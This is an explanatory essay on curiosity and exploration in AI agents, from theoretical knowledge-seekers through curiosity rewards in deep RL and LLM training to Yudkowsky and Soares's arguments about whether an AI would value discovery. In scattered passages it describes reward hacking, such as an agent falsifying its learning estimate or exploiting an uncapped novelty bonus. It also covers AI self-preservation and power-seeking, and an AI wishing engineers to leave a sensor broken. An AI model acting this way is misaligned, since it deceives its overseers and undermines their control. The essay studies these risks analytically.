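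These theorems concern agents that seek rewards, and do not show that a pure knowledge-seeker would kill itself. Orseau and his colleagues found that their information-seeker avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. It does so because an agent usually learns little in a trap, so it is less protected when the dangerous action is itself informative. Suppose that safe experiments could teach an agent 8 bits, and one dangerous experiment would teach it another 5 but has a 50% chance of destroying it once it has seen the result. If the agent does the dangerous experiment first, it can expect 5 + 0.5 × 8 = 9 bits. If it does that experiment last, it gets all 13. A patient knowledge-seeker would therefore be careful for as long as it had safe things to learn, and then do the dangerous experiment.

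Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploring to a mentor, who could be a person. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help. In a simple simulated world with a trap and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. The method requires a mentor who can be trusted not to do anything disastrous, and it gives up the guarantee that the agent will find the best possible behaviour. A reader of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, an online discussion of the theorem, suggested a similar compromise, in which an agent is compared only with simple strategies that don't include the best one.

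A later paper on ideal agents, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), argues that an agent with a built-in preference for situations it can control will tend to seek power even when it doesn't need power for anything else. The paper extends this warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth out of pure curiosity. However, the mathematics concerns the preference for control, so the warning applies to a curious agent only if it also has that preference or needs control to learn.

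### From ideal agents to real ones

The guarantees for information-seeking agents assume that the true environment is among the models the agent considers from the start. A real system can consider only a limited set of models, and probably none of them is exactly right. An agent without the true environment in its set could become very confident in the least bad model and expect to learn little more, even though it is still badly wrong. It could also mistake noise for information if its models were too crude to recognise the noise.

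The theorem on fatal exploration is also far from engineering practice. It describes what happens, given unlimited time, to an agent that would eventually master every computable environment, and nobody has built a system with that guarantee. A cautious robot might run for decades without trying everything, and a careless one might drive off a roof on its first day for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

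Building a knowledge-seeker that leaves the delusion box alone also poses a practical problem. The ideal agent calculates the value of each plan directly from its beliefs, without an external reward signal. A developer would more likely write a program to estimate how much a reinforcement learner had learned and use that estimate as its reward. If the system learned to seek this reward for its own sake, it would have the same reason as Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner to falsify the estimate. It could then receive rewards for enormous information gains while learning nothing.

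## Curiosity rewards and self-training in deep learning, 2015 to 2026

In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, Montezuma's Revenge was the only game in which DQN got 0% of the average human score. The game's first level has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles, and the points are hundreds of steps apart. A program that presses buttons at random gets out of the first room about once every few million steps. DQN learned only from points, so it had almost nothing to learn from there.

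One remedy is to add a reward for reaching new places. A common choice is 1/√n, where *n* is the number of visits to that place so far, which gives 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. But a complicated game rarely shows exactly the same picture twice, so almost every screen would count as new. In 2016 researchers replaced the count with an estimate of how familiar a screen looked, and their program found 15 of the 24 rooms.

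### Rewarding errors in prediction

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, returned to Schmidhuber's first idea, a reward for errors in prediction. To keep noise, such as leaves moving in a breeze, from holding the agent's attention, their method tries to ignore anything that has nothing to do with the agent:

1. One network, the encoder, turns each screen into a short list of numbers, called features.
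2. A second network looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training the encoder to help with this guess makes it keep useful details, such as how close the agent is to a wall. Moving leaves don't help, so the features tend to leave them out.
3. A third network takes the features before the action, together with the action, and predicts the features afterwards.
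4. The agent receives a reward proportional to the squared difference between the predicted and actual features, plus any points from the game.
5. All the networks learn from the new experience, so a familiar situation usually pays less each time.

If the third network predicts the features (0.2, 0.9) and they turn out to be (0.2, 0.1), for example, the squared difference is 0.64.

Pathak and colleagues first tested this in a nine-room map from the shooting game Doom, where the agent got one point for finding a vest and nothing otherwise. When it started 270 steps from the vest, an agent without the error reward never learned to find it, while an agent with the reward learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, agents with the reward succeeded in 66% of training runs. Filling 40% of the picture with static did not stop the agent, though it badly hurt a version that predicted raw pixels.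 As a check, they also gave some agents rewards of random size, and none of those agents reached the vest.

An agent trained with the same reward, and no points from the game, got through about 30% of the first level of Super Mario Bros. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, perhaps because dying early meant seeing only scenery it already knew. It could not get past a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to cross. Because it always fell in, it never received a reward for reaching the other side.

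The skill did not always last. When Pathak and colleagues moved the trained agent to the third level, it covered an average distance of 319, but after further training there on the error reward alone, it covered only 98. It could not pass one obstacle, and everything before that obstacle was familiar, so it received almost no reward and its behaviour got worse. The researchers compare this to boredom. An agent that wanted skill for its own sake might have kept practising at the obstacle.

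In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the error reward alone in 54 games and simulations. One version scored more points than random play in about three-quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, each broken brick made a new pattern. Losing brought back the original wall, which the agent could already predict, so it learned to stay alive. An agent that controlled both paddles in the tennis game Pong learned to keep the ball in play for so long that it broke the software running the game. OpenAI also reports that, against the built-in opponent, the agent tried to prolong the game instead of winning. In Bowling, an agent trained on the error reward did better than agents trained on the score, apparently because the scoreboard flashed unpredictably after a strike.

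In a few games these agents did worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty often earns points because designers build games to lead players from one new thing to the next. Nobody designs a factory that way, so an agent with this reward might neglect the crates there.

### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues also built a maze of nine rooms, where the agent started at one end and got a point for reaching the other. The agent never found the goal without an error reward, but with one it usually learned to reach it every time. They then added a television, whose novelty drew the agent away from the goal, and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*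 (Savinov and Lillicrap, 2018) describes such an agent as eventually staying in front of the television forever, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong.

Pathak's features were supposed to leave out noise, but according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), they fail when the agent holds the TV's remote control. A change of channel shows which action the agent took, so the encoder keeps the picture. An agent can also get stuck even when nothing is random. In another simulated maze, Savinov and Lillicrap's agent had a laser-like gadget that left marks on walls. With Pathak's reward, it kept marking walls instead of searching the maze, because the marks were too hard for it to predict.

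This looks a lot like entertainment, because the agent changed channels for the stimulation, learned nothing it could use later, and neglected its task. Savinov and Lillicrap call it procrastination, and OpenAI compares the agent to a gambler at a slot machine. The gambler seems the better comparison, because a person watching television usually cares what is on. This agent's reward depends only on how badly it predicts the picture, so a good film earns it no more than static does. A person would also tire of switching at random, while the agent's ten-thousandth change of channel can earn almost as much reward as its hundredth. These agents were still receiving the reward, so the experiment does not show whether they would have kept watching without it.

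Savinov and Lillicrap's own method produces an agent that behaves more like a human viewer. The agent stores what it has seen in memory and receives a reward only for observations that would take many steps to reach from anything stored there. Once it has seen every programme, it gets little reward from the television, even though the order of the channels is still random. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) reports that this method did better than Pathak's in 3D mazes.

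### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to keep a prediction error as the reward while removing the effect of chance. It uses two networks:

1. The target network starts with random settings, which never change. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that have no meaning.
2. The predictor network sees the same screen and tries to produce the same numbers.
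3. The agent receives a reward equal to the squared difference between the two lists.
4. The predictor learns from the screens that the agent has visited, so its error falls on those screens and on similar ones.

Suppose the target turns the first room into (3, 7) and the untrained predictor outputs (5, 1). The reward is the squared difference, 4 + 36 = 40. After many visits the predictor might output (3.1, 6.9), which reduces the reward to 0.02. When the agent enters a new room, the predictor is wrong again and the reward rises.

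In Pathak's method, a network predicts what will happen next, which may depend on chance. In random network distillation, the predictor network learns to match a target network's output for the current screen, and that output is fixed. If a television switches at random among ten channels, nobody can predict the next channel, but the predictor can learn the target's output for all ten pictures. The two networks also have the same structure, so the predictor can represent the right output. OpenAI calls the method immune to the television problem. That seems right for a television with a few channels, but one that kept showing new pictures might keep the agent watching for much longer.

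Burda and colleagues compared methods on Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents in the table also received the game's points.

| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with an error reward for predicting what comes next | 400 |
| Agent with no added reward | 2,497 |
| Best earlier program under similar conditions | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Agent with random network distillation | 8,152 |

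The agent in the first row predicted random features of the next screen, instead of the learned features that Pathak's method uses. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of the one it had chosen, so at a doorway the agent could not predict which room it would be in next. The doorway acted much like a noisy television, and the agent scored much less than an agent with no added reward.

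In a separate experiment that did not reward agents for points, most runs with random network distillation reached a best score of 6,700, and one run found 21 rooms. In the longest training with both rewards, one run found all 24 rooms, finished the first level and scored 17,500. These agents needed far more experience than a person does. Most trained on almost two billion frames, about a year of continuous play at the normal 60 frames a second.

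The method didn't help in every game. It earned no points in Pitfall! and scored 8,666 in Private Eye, where the average human scores 69,571. It also had limits in Montezuma's Revenge. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving easier doors closed. Opening an easy door brings an immediate reward, and the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to outweigh it. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method explores the results of short-term decisions well but cannot handle exploration that requires a long plan.

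Burda and colleagues also noticed a habit they call "dancing with skulls". After collecting all the points it knew how to get, the agent often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. They suggest that the curiosity reward for these moments stays high because they are hard to reach, so the agent has seen few of them.

New information can be useless even when it isn't noise. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes a "curse of curiosity", in which an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its whole life on irrelevant facts. For example, a factory AI using random network distillation could get a reward for looking at every label in the warehouse. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) modifies this method by replacing the target network's fixed outputs with random samples to make the size of the reward more consistent.

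### Curiosity rewards for language models

Developers now train language models on problems whose final answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. The model writes out its reasoning, and training makes it more likely to repeat reasoning that led to a correct answer. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the chance of finding a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time, but fifty steps only about 0.5% of the time.

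Training can make this worse by teaching the model to repeat the few approaches that worked early on. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) describes how models trained only on accuracy stop improving or get worse because they explore too little. It adds a small, capped bonus for reasoning where the model was uncertain what to write next. The survey lists rewards for novelty or curiosity among the other remedies.

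Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, measured how much such a reward helps. They first tried counting. Their program sorted the model's solutions into groups by similarity and gave a bonus for solutions from rare groups. Most solutions ended up in the same few groups, because the program could not tell different lines of reasoning apart. So they used the model's own probabilities instead. The bonus is

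surprise bonus = −(average log probability of each word in the solution)

It is high when the model has written something that it considered unlikely. They cap the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and the cap is 0.25. If a familiar solution gets a bonus of 0.05 and an unfamiliar one reaches the cap, the totals are:

| | Familiar solution | Unfamiliar solution |
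|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.95 | −0.75 |

The model gains most from a correct solution it would rarely have written and loses most from a confident mistake. Without the cap, strange nonsense with a bonus of 3 would earn 2 in total, more than any correct answer in the table. Dai and colleagues warn that a model could learn to exploit an uncapped bonus in this way.

They also tested a second bonus, proportional to the disagreement among several estimators of how well a solution is going. Each estimator learns from a different sample of past solutions, so the estimators disagree most about kinds of solution that are rare in those samples.

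The method improved results on four sets of mathematics problems. On the hardest set, from the AIME competition, the gain over ordinary training was about 3 percentage points. The method also reduced a side effect in which the model's confidence gradually stopped matching its accuracy. The gain is modest, and mathematics problems with checkable answers suit the method well, because the checker can reject solutions that are strange but wrong.

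The reward that Dai and colleagues call curiosity is for unusual writing, whether or not the model learns anything about the world. They typically reduce this bonus during training, so the last stage mostly rewards correctness. The bonus's influence may therefore fade, as with the shaping rewards described earlier. A higher mathematics score does not show that the model has come to value novelty for its own sake.

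In other systems, "curiosity" is even less like a final goal. In *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps looks up outside information when it is uncertain in an unfamiliar app. It then writes a card about the app so that it will be less uncertain next time. The agent stops seeking information when it knows enough to continue.

### Practice that the designer orders

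AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows how far practice can take a program without a curiosity reward. It started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and within a day of training played each game better than any human. Before each move, its network suggests good moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses both to look several moves ahead. The search usually finds a better move than the network would on its own. After the game, AlphaZero trains the network to suggest the moves the search chose and to predict who won, then uses the improved network in the next games. AlphaZero always plays against itself, so its practice gets harder as it improves.

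A game provides its own exercises and a clear winner, but most other skills don't. Absolute Zero, a method that Andrew Zhao and colleagues published in 2025, has a language model invent programming exercises and then solve them, while a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model's reward for inventing an exercise is

exercise reward = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), or 0 if every attempt fails

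The model receives a reward of 0.875 for an exercise if one attempt in eight succeeds, and nothing if all eight succeed or all eight fail. This encourages it to set exercises that are difficult but possible. Schmidhuber's 1997 system, in which two programs bet against each other, created a similar incentive.

A form of the television problem can arise here too. Suppose the model generates an exercise that asks for the millionth digit of an enormous calculation's result to be identified as odd or even, and has no way to work it out. It will guess correctly about half the time, so this formula gives the exercise about 0.5 however often the model repeats it, although the model learns nothing. Designers have to exclude such exercises or make lucky guesses unlikely.

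In many systems, the designer chooses the exercises. The 2026 survey describes curriculum learning, in which developers arrange problems from easy to hard or start the model partway through a solution. Absolute Zero's model chooses what to practise but not whether to practise, because its developers wrote a program that makes it invent and solve exercises until they stop it. These systems show that practice can make an AI much more capable, but they are not evidence that a capable AI would decide to practise.

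### When practice pays

An agent that practises only as a means should do so if

(later tasks) × (increase in the chance of success) × (value of a success) > cost of practice

Suppose practice reduces an agent's total reward by 40 but raises its chance of success by 5 percentage points on later tasks, each with a reward of 10. The agent gains 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 per task on average, so practice is worthwhile only if more than 40 / 0.5 = 80 tasks remain. An agent with only 10 tasks left would lose 40 to gain 5, so it should start work immediately.

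This calculation suggests a way to test whether an agent chooses to practice. Experimenters would give the agent a new kind of task, a simulator that uses up a limited resource when run, and a way to keep what it learns, but no instruction to rehearse. A language model's weights usually don't change while it works as an agent, so it may be able to improve only by writing notes to itself. The experimenters would then vary the number of tasks still to come.

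An agent that practises only to do its tasks better should rehearse when it expects 200 tasks but not when it expects 10. It should work on what it does badly, and stop if it learns that the tasks have been cancelled or that its notes will disappear. If it rehearses the same amount in every case, it may be repeating a habit from training. If it keeps giving up other things it wants in order to rehearse, even when it knows the skill has no further use, that would be some evidence that it wants skill as an end.

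The experimenters would also have to distinguish practice from information-seeking. An agent might learn from one run in a simulator that a machine jams at high speed, and if it wanted only this fact, it would need no more runs. An agent that is practicing should repeat something it already knows how to do, and its results should gradually improve.

### Whether copies need to play

Like the oven test for 1,000 factories, practice can be worthwhile for many copies that share the result even when it isn't for one. Suppose 1,000 copies have 10 tasks each:

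| Plan | Cost | Gain | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copy practises | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every copy practises | 40,000 | 5,000 | −35,000 |
| One copy practises and shares the skill | 40 | 5,000 | 4,960 |

One copy should therefore practise for all of them if sharing costs less than about 5 per copy. With these numbers, nine copies would be enough to make practice worthwhile.

The writer Gwern uses this advantage of copying to argue that AIs may not need play. He made the argument in a comment on Nate Soares's 2023 essay about whether a mind needs to be curious, and a nearly identical version on his own site is titled *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He suggests that a whole population of AIs could pool its raw experience, in addition to each new body getting a copy of a trained network, as in his example of the robot cat. Cats can't pool their experience, and people can share only the small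 part of theirs that they can put into words.

The calculation supports Gwern's argument for each copy separately, since 999 of the 1,000 never practise. But sharing can also increase the total amount of practice. Suppose each further session takes another 40 and adds half as much skill as the one before. The first session is worthwhile only if more than 80 tasks follow it, and this threshold doubles with each further session. An agent with 10 tasks should therefore not practise. The 1,000 copies have 10,000 tasks between them, so they should do seven sessions, because the threshold is 5,120 tasks for the seventh and 10,240 for the eighth. Someone who watched only one copy would probably conclude that these AIs don't need practice, even though the group does more of it than a single agent with 10 tasks could justify.

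Gwern makes a similar argument about curiosity. He thinks that existing recordings of people, simulations or a large group of robots might supply all the experience an AI needs, and that even occasional random actions work surprisingly well. Programs that learned from recordings of expert players matched or beat human experts at Montezuma's Revenge, which gives his argument some support. But random actions work badly when success requires a long, exact sequence. If there are four possible actions at each step, a particular sequence of 20 comes up by chance about once in 1.1 trillion attempts, so a thousand copies of a program would still need about 1.1 billion attempts each.

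For such cases, Gwern suggests that each copy could act as if one hypothesis were certain, with more copies assigned to the more likely hypotheses. In the original factory example, 60 of 100 copies would replace the press and 40 would replace the oven. Each copy would look stubborn rather than curious, but together they would soon find out which machine was at fault. If all the factories had the same fault, this would waste many machines, because one factory could have tested the press for everyone. Copies with different problems would benefit less from that one test.

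Differences between copies also limit the argument about practice. Suppose each of the 1,000 copies has 100 tasks in its own factory, and practising on one factory's machines doesn't help in any other. Each copy would gain 50 from practice and lose 40, so all of them should practise. If a trained network could adapt to each factory as quickly as Gwern's robot cat adapts to a new body, each copy would lose almost nothing by practising locally. Quick adaptation has worked for robot hands and small football-playing robots. It may work less well in a factory whose machines have faults that nobody thought to simulate.

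## Whether an AI would value curiosity and fun for themselves, 2009 to 2026

Training can make a factory AI explore and practice skills, but that doesn't determine whether it will like doing either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, took up this question in January 2009 in a series of essays on what he called fun theory. He wrote mostly about people, and wanted to know what kind of future they would enjoy living in and whether other minds would enjoy the same things.

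### What people want from novelty

Yudkowsky condensed the series into short pieces of advice in *31 Laws of Fun*. Life needs novelty, preferably the kind that teaches people something, and it has to keep up with how fast they learn. Someone who gets smarter will get bored sooner but can take on challenges that used to be too hard. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, and telling people a truth they haven't worked out yet doesn't always help them.

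The last point separates motives that are easy to confuse. Suppose someone offers to tell the factory AI why the oven wobbles on Tuesdays. An AI that wants the explanation so it can make more crates will accept, and so will one that just wants to know. An AI that enjoys working things out might refuse, because hearing the answer would spoil the puzzle.

Human boredom is also selective. MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* (2013) summarises another of Yudkowsky's essays as saying that people don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking, but do want to get bored with playing the same level of the same game over and over, even if the shade of the pixels changes. A machine could easily draw the line elsewhere. For example, an agent trained with random network distillation might well get a fresh reward for the new colours.

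In *Value is Fragile*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagined a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. He also imagined a mind that wants the feeling of discovery but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything. It would feel that it was making one breakthrough after another while learning nothing, much like the agents that used the delusion box.

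He argued that evolution had turned exploration from a useful policy into something people want for its own sake. He thought most possible agents that maximise expected utility would explore only as far as it was efficient, then repeatedly use the best option they had found. This was his reply to an objection he expected from some readers, that boredom must be universal because a mind that never tried anything new would fail.

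### How long the cheesecake eater explores

Yudkowsky made the same argument with Nate Soares in the supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their cheesecake eater has a billion galaxies, so spending one on the search for new recipes uses up about a billionth of what it has. The search is worthwhile if it improves the final recipe by more than one part in a billion. The eater would also try any technology with the slightest chance of helping before it stopped exploring, so it would not be technologically backward. It would know that people would find its life boring, but it would not care.

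A smaller version shows how exploration depends on the time left. Suppose an untried recipe is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, and the AI's best recipe so far scores *b*, which is above 0.5. Trying a new one costs *b* − 0.5 on average, because the new one will probably be worse. But it might be better, and the AI could then use it for all *n* cheesecakes still to come. The AI should try something new as long as

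n × (1 − b)² / 2 > b − 0.5

| Cheesecakes to eat | Best score at which it stops exploring | New recipes tried, on average | Share of all cheesecakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.97 | about 30 | 3% |
| 1 million | 0.999 | about 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.99997 | about 32,000 | 0.003% |

The AI tries more recipes when it expects to make more cheesecakes, but those trials make up a smaller share of the total. Someone who watched the first 10,000 of a billion cheesecakes would probably see no recipe repeated, and could learn very little from this about whether the AI liked novelty.

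The result depends on the existence of a perfect score. Suppose instead that every recipe scores at least 1, and the chance of scoring above any higher level *x* is 1/x². A new recipe then always has a small chance of being far better. By the same reasoning, an AI with a large number of cheesecakes to eat would use about 40% of them, on average, to try new recipes.

This gives some support to people who think Yudkowsky dismissed boredom too quickly. They point out that an efficient searcher avoids repeating itself, so it will act as if it were bored by repetition while most of the possibilities are unexplored. Whether the future becomes repetitive then depends on whether the AI runs out of new discoveries that serve its goal. An AI that makes titanium cubes might run out, because there is probably a best way to make one. There may always be more useful theorems to find, but this AI would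 want only those that help with cubes.

Another objection is that people differ in how much novelty they want. Some will happily play the same racing game thousands of times, and many stay with an approach that keeps bringing them money and status. Yudkowsky replied that such lives are less repetitive than they look, since the same people don't order the same meal every day or watch the same film every time they go to the cinema. A player who returns to an old game may also be noticing smaller details or enjoying the company of friends. Even so, if the taste for novelty varies this much among people, it is unlikely that every intelligent machine must share it.

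### Learning without liking it

Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that people make a similar mistake about survival when they assume a robot must fear death to avoid it. A robot sent to fetch coffee will fail if a truck hits it, so a robot that can plan will avoid the truck even if it has no fear of death. In the same way, an AI that needs knowledge can seek it without enjoying the search.

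One objection is that nobody can calculate the value of a discovery they can't imagine. A curious person might dig up an odd patch of ground and find treasure, while a calculating AI would see no reason to dig. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people's hunches about where to look come from a long record of which kinds of investigation proved useful, and that an AI could keep such a record itself. It might then investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging took little effort.

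Suppose one in 1,000 odd patches hides something worth 500 crates. Digging under one is then worth half a crate on average, so the AI should dig whenever digging would lose it less than that. It doesn't need to guess what is there. The formula for the value of information normally uses a list of particular answers and the value of each, but an estimate for a whole class of oddities can be enough.

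Human curiosity does not reliably lead people to useful information. For a long time, people were satisfied with the explanation that Thor was throwing lightning bolts, and students are often bored by the mathematics that really explains lightning. Someone who needs the information in a very dull book may read it despite being more curious about almost anything else. An AI that chose what to read by its estimated usefulness could read the dull book first.

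### Why a cube-maker would refuse the pleasure

Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes and could give itself the ability to enjoy discovery. It refuses because it compares futures by counting cubes, and it predicts that its happy successor would spend resources on happiness and make fewer of them. It refuses even though it correctly predicts that it would be happy after the change and would never want to change back.

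They ask the reader to consider the opposite offer, a pill that would make a person care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, the person would beg others not to reverse the change, because that would mean fewer cubes, but this is no reason to take the pill now.

An AI that already wanted to feel good would still have to decide what should trigger the feeling. It could make the feeling depend on learning something new or leave it on all the time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a taste for discovery to a drug that delights people whenever they open a car door. The drug would not make anyone better at buying groceries, and an addict might keep opening and closing the door without getting in.

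As part of their case, they suggest that people feel pleasure and pain because of the way human intelligence evolved on top of a mammalian brain, which in turn evolved on top of a reptilian one. This resembles the "triune brain" theory, which neuroscientists have largely abandoned, partly because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three supposed layers. But the argument doesn't depend on this account of evolution. The chess program Stockfish, for example, beats the best human players without any sign of needing to enjoy winning.

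A more important assumption is that the AI already estimates the value of information well. If it doesn't, a taste for discovery might lead to more cubes, just as a reward for novelty helped the forgetful bird catch more worms. A cube-maker that knew its estimates were poor might then have a reason to take the pill. But it would be safer to adopt a rule, such as spending 5% of its time on things it doesn't understand, which it could cancel once its estimates improved. A new final goal would be much harder to cancel, because the AI's successor would want to keep it.

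### Curiosity before calculation

A system at the start of training can't reason that looking for surprises would be useful, because it doesn't yet know that there is anything to learn. Among researchers who expect future AIs to learn much as brains do, some therefore think a built-in curiosity drive is close to essential. The drive would give the system a reason to investigate before it could work one out for itself. Later, the system could look for surprises while trying to invent a better solar cell, for instance, because it had found that this helps with inventions. Its developers might then be able to turn the drive off without making the system less capable.

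AlphaZero learned when to protect its queen and when to give it up without a built-in desire to protect it, even though losing the queen is usually very costly. A capable AI could likewise learn when to investigate without a built-in desire to do so. But AlphaZero got a clear result after every game, whereas the first programs that tried Montezuma's Revenge got almost no feedback to learn from.

A curiosity drive may not be enough by itself. A system that wanted only to find new patterns might spend all its time studying the shapes of clouds, or a mathematical puzzle that it could run in its own memory. Babies seem to be born with a tendency to pay attention to faces and speech, which directs their curiosity towards other people. Developers might have to build a similar tendency into an AI.

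These arguments apply less clearly to language models. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text chosen by its developers, so it can learn a great deal about the world without deciding what to investigate. If developers then train it with rewards, it can already know what an experiment is. Gwern's *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* gives another reason the arguments may not apply, which is that copies of an AI can pool their experience.

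The effect of turning off the drive is also unclear, because the system may by then have learned to want novelty for its own sake. Human desires, at least, persist even when acting on them no longer serves the purpose they evolved for. For example, people still enjoy sex when they use contraception.

### Rules of thumb

Even a very capable AI could not calculate the value of every question it might ask. Real problems have far more than 20 possible experiments, but suppose the AI has only 20, each with two possible results, and wants to plan a series of five. There are 1,860,480 ways to choose five experiments in order and 32 possible sets of results for each, or nearly 60 million combinations. It would have to consider even more if it chose each experiment in light of the previous result.

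Such an AI would need shortcuts, such as investigating whatever surprises it most or not repeating a search that has just failed. Some animals appear to search with many short moves and an occasional long one, which can work well when food is scarce and scattered. An observer might interpret any of these shortcuts as curiosity or boredom.

Limited computing power therefore gives an AI good reason to act curiously when it hasn't done the calculation, but this doesn't show that the AI would want discoveries for their own sake. The difference would appear when a shortcut stopped working. An AI that merely used surprise as a guide should stop using it after learning that a broken sensor causes all the surprises in one part of the factory, whereas an AI that wanted surprises might ask the engineers to leave the sensor broken.

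In practice the two could be hard to tell apart. A system that has followed a shortcut through millions of training episodes might keep following it without checking whether it still helps. That would be a habit rather than a final goal, since the system might do nothing to defend it. But it would waste as much time in the factory as a final goal would, at least until someone told the AI to stop.

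### Whether intelligence includes interest

Venkatesh Rao's *Intelligence Reconsidered* (2017) defines intelligence as the ability to think interesting thoughts. Rao, a writer and consultant, tells a possibly invented story about a champion sprinter who says he runs fast because running is painful and he wants to get it over with. The story is funny because we expect great runners to enjoy running. Rao thinks people treat machine intelligence as if it were that sprinter, a mind that thinks only to reach a result and would rather not think at all.

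His main argument is that a mediocre mind that enjoys thinking may end up doing more of it than a brilliant mind that doesn't, because the first will continue until it is tired or bored and the second will stop as soon as it has an answer. He also expects a mind that thinks only for results to seek an orderly environment and useful colleagues, while one that thinks for pleasure will seek mystery and colleagues who can surprise it.

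This describes many people well, but it is weaker as a prediction about machines. A person who doesn't enjoy thinking has to overcome boredom and fatigue, but a program may have neither. An AI with a hard goal, such as curing cancer, would also have to keep thinking whether or not it found biology interesting. Under Rao's definition, a machine that cured cancer without interest would not be intelligent, but it might still do harm.

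His suggestion about surroundings is more useful because it could help to identify curiosity in practice. A factory AI that wanted only to make crates would try to make the factory predictable. If an AI kept a few machines unpredictable even though it made fewer crates as a result, and it had nothing else to gain, that would be better evidence of a taste for surprise than the questions it asked.

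Some people treat behaviour with no outside reward as a possible sign that an AI has reached general intelligence. They draw on psychology experiments. Edward Tolman's rats learned their way around a maze with no food in it, then quickly used what they had learned once food appeared. Edward Deci found that paying people to solve puzzles could make them less interested in the puzzles afterwards. If humans and other animals value things like mastery and exploration so highly, an AI that started to do the same might be becoming more like them.

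But developers can build an internal reward into a system at any level of ability, even a very simple program. The agent that played Super Mario Bros. without receiving any points had only an internal reward, and it couldn't get across a pit.

Such a system would not necessarily be harmless either. Supporters of active inference often say that their agents do not maximise reward, but one supporter, replying to the argument about general intelligence, has said that these agents would still converge on instrumental goals. Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeker shows how this can happen without an outside reward, because it tries to survive so that it can keep learning.

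### Whether a curious AI would remove its curiosity

Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well choose to replace it with a more efficient calculation. This suggestion is harder to accept because the story of the titanium cubes seems to imply the opposite. The cube-maker refuses to start wanting happiness because it judges the change by its present goal. An AI that already wanted discoveries would also judge the change by its present goals, and would notice that its successor would make fewer discoveries.

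Suppose the factory AI wants crates and also values each discovery as much as a tenth of a crate. It can choose among three plans:

| Plan | Crates | Discoveries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only useful research | 100 | 10 | 101 |
| Some extra research | 99 | 25 | 101.5 |
| Much extra research | 90 | 40 | 94 |

The AI chooses some extra research. If it removed its curiosity, it would later care only about crates and choose the first plan, which it now scores at 101. It would gain a crate and lose 15 discoveries, which is a bad trade by its present standard. The size of the drive doesn't change this. An AI that already chooses the best plan by its own standard can't get a better result by letting a successor with a different standard choose, unless having the drive is itself a disadvantage.

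The replacement would make sense in some cases. The AI might investigate things out of habit while wanting only crates, and then a better method of choosing what to investigate would be a pure gain. Or its curiosity might work like a compulsion, forcing it into the third plan although it prefers the second. Removing the compulsion would raise its score from 94 to 101. Weakening the compulsion until the AI could choose freely would raise the score to 101.5, but might be harder. The AI might also remove its curiosity under pressure, for example if it expected its developers to shut down any system that wasted time on puzzles.

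Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this in a footnote, which says that almost all AIs with limited resources will want to use them efficiently, so there is pressure to make their search for valuable information more efficient "if they don't otherwise prefer doing it in an emotional way". The claim is reasonable with that condition, but it no longer covers an AI that wants discoveries as an end. Such an AI would also want to be efficient, so that it could discover more. It might stop experimenting at random and calculate which experiment would teach it the most per hour.

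Both halves of the argument suggest that early training matters a great deal. An AI that wants discoveries has a reason to keep wanting them, while one that doesn't has little reason to start. This assumes the AI has settled goals and some way to protect them. A half-trained system may have neither, so further training could still add or remove curiosity without the system having any control over the change.

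### Drives that people might not recognise

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence will most likely calculate the value of information coldly, but they allow that language models may end up with some useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as happened with humans. An AI rewarded for random exploration early in training might develop its own instincts and desires about what is worth knowing. They also accept that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train language models to reason, looks a little like a system of pleasure and pain, though they doubt that it produces the same arrangement as in humans.

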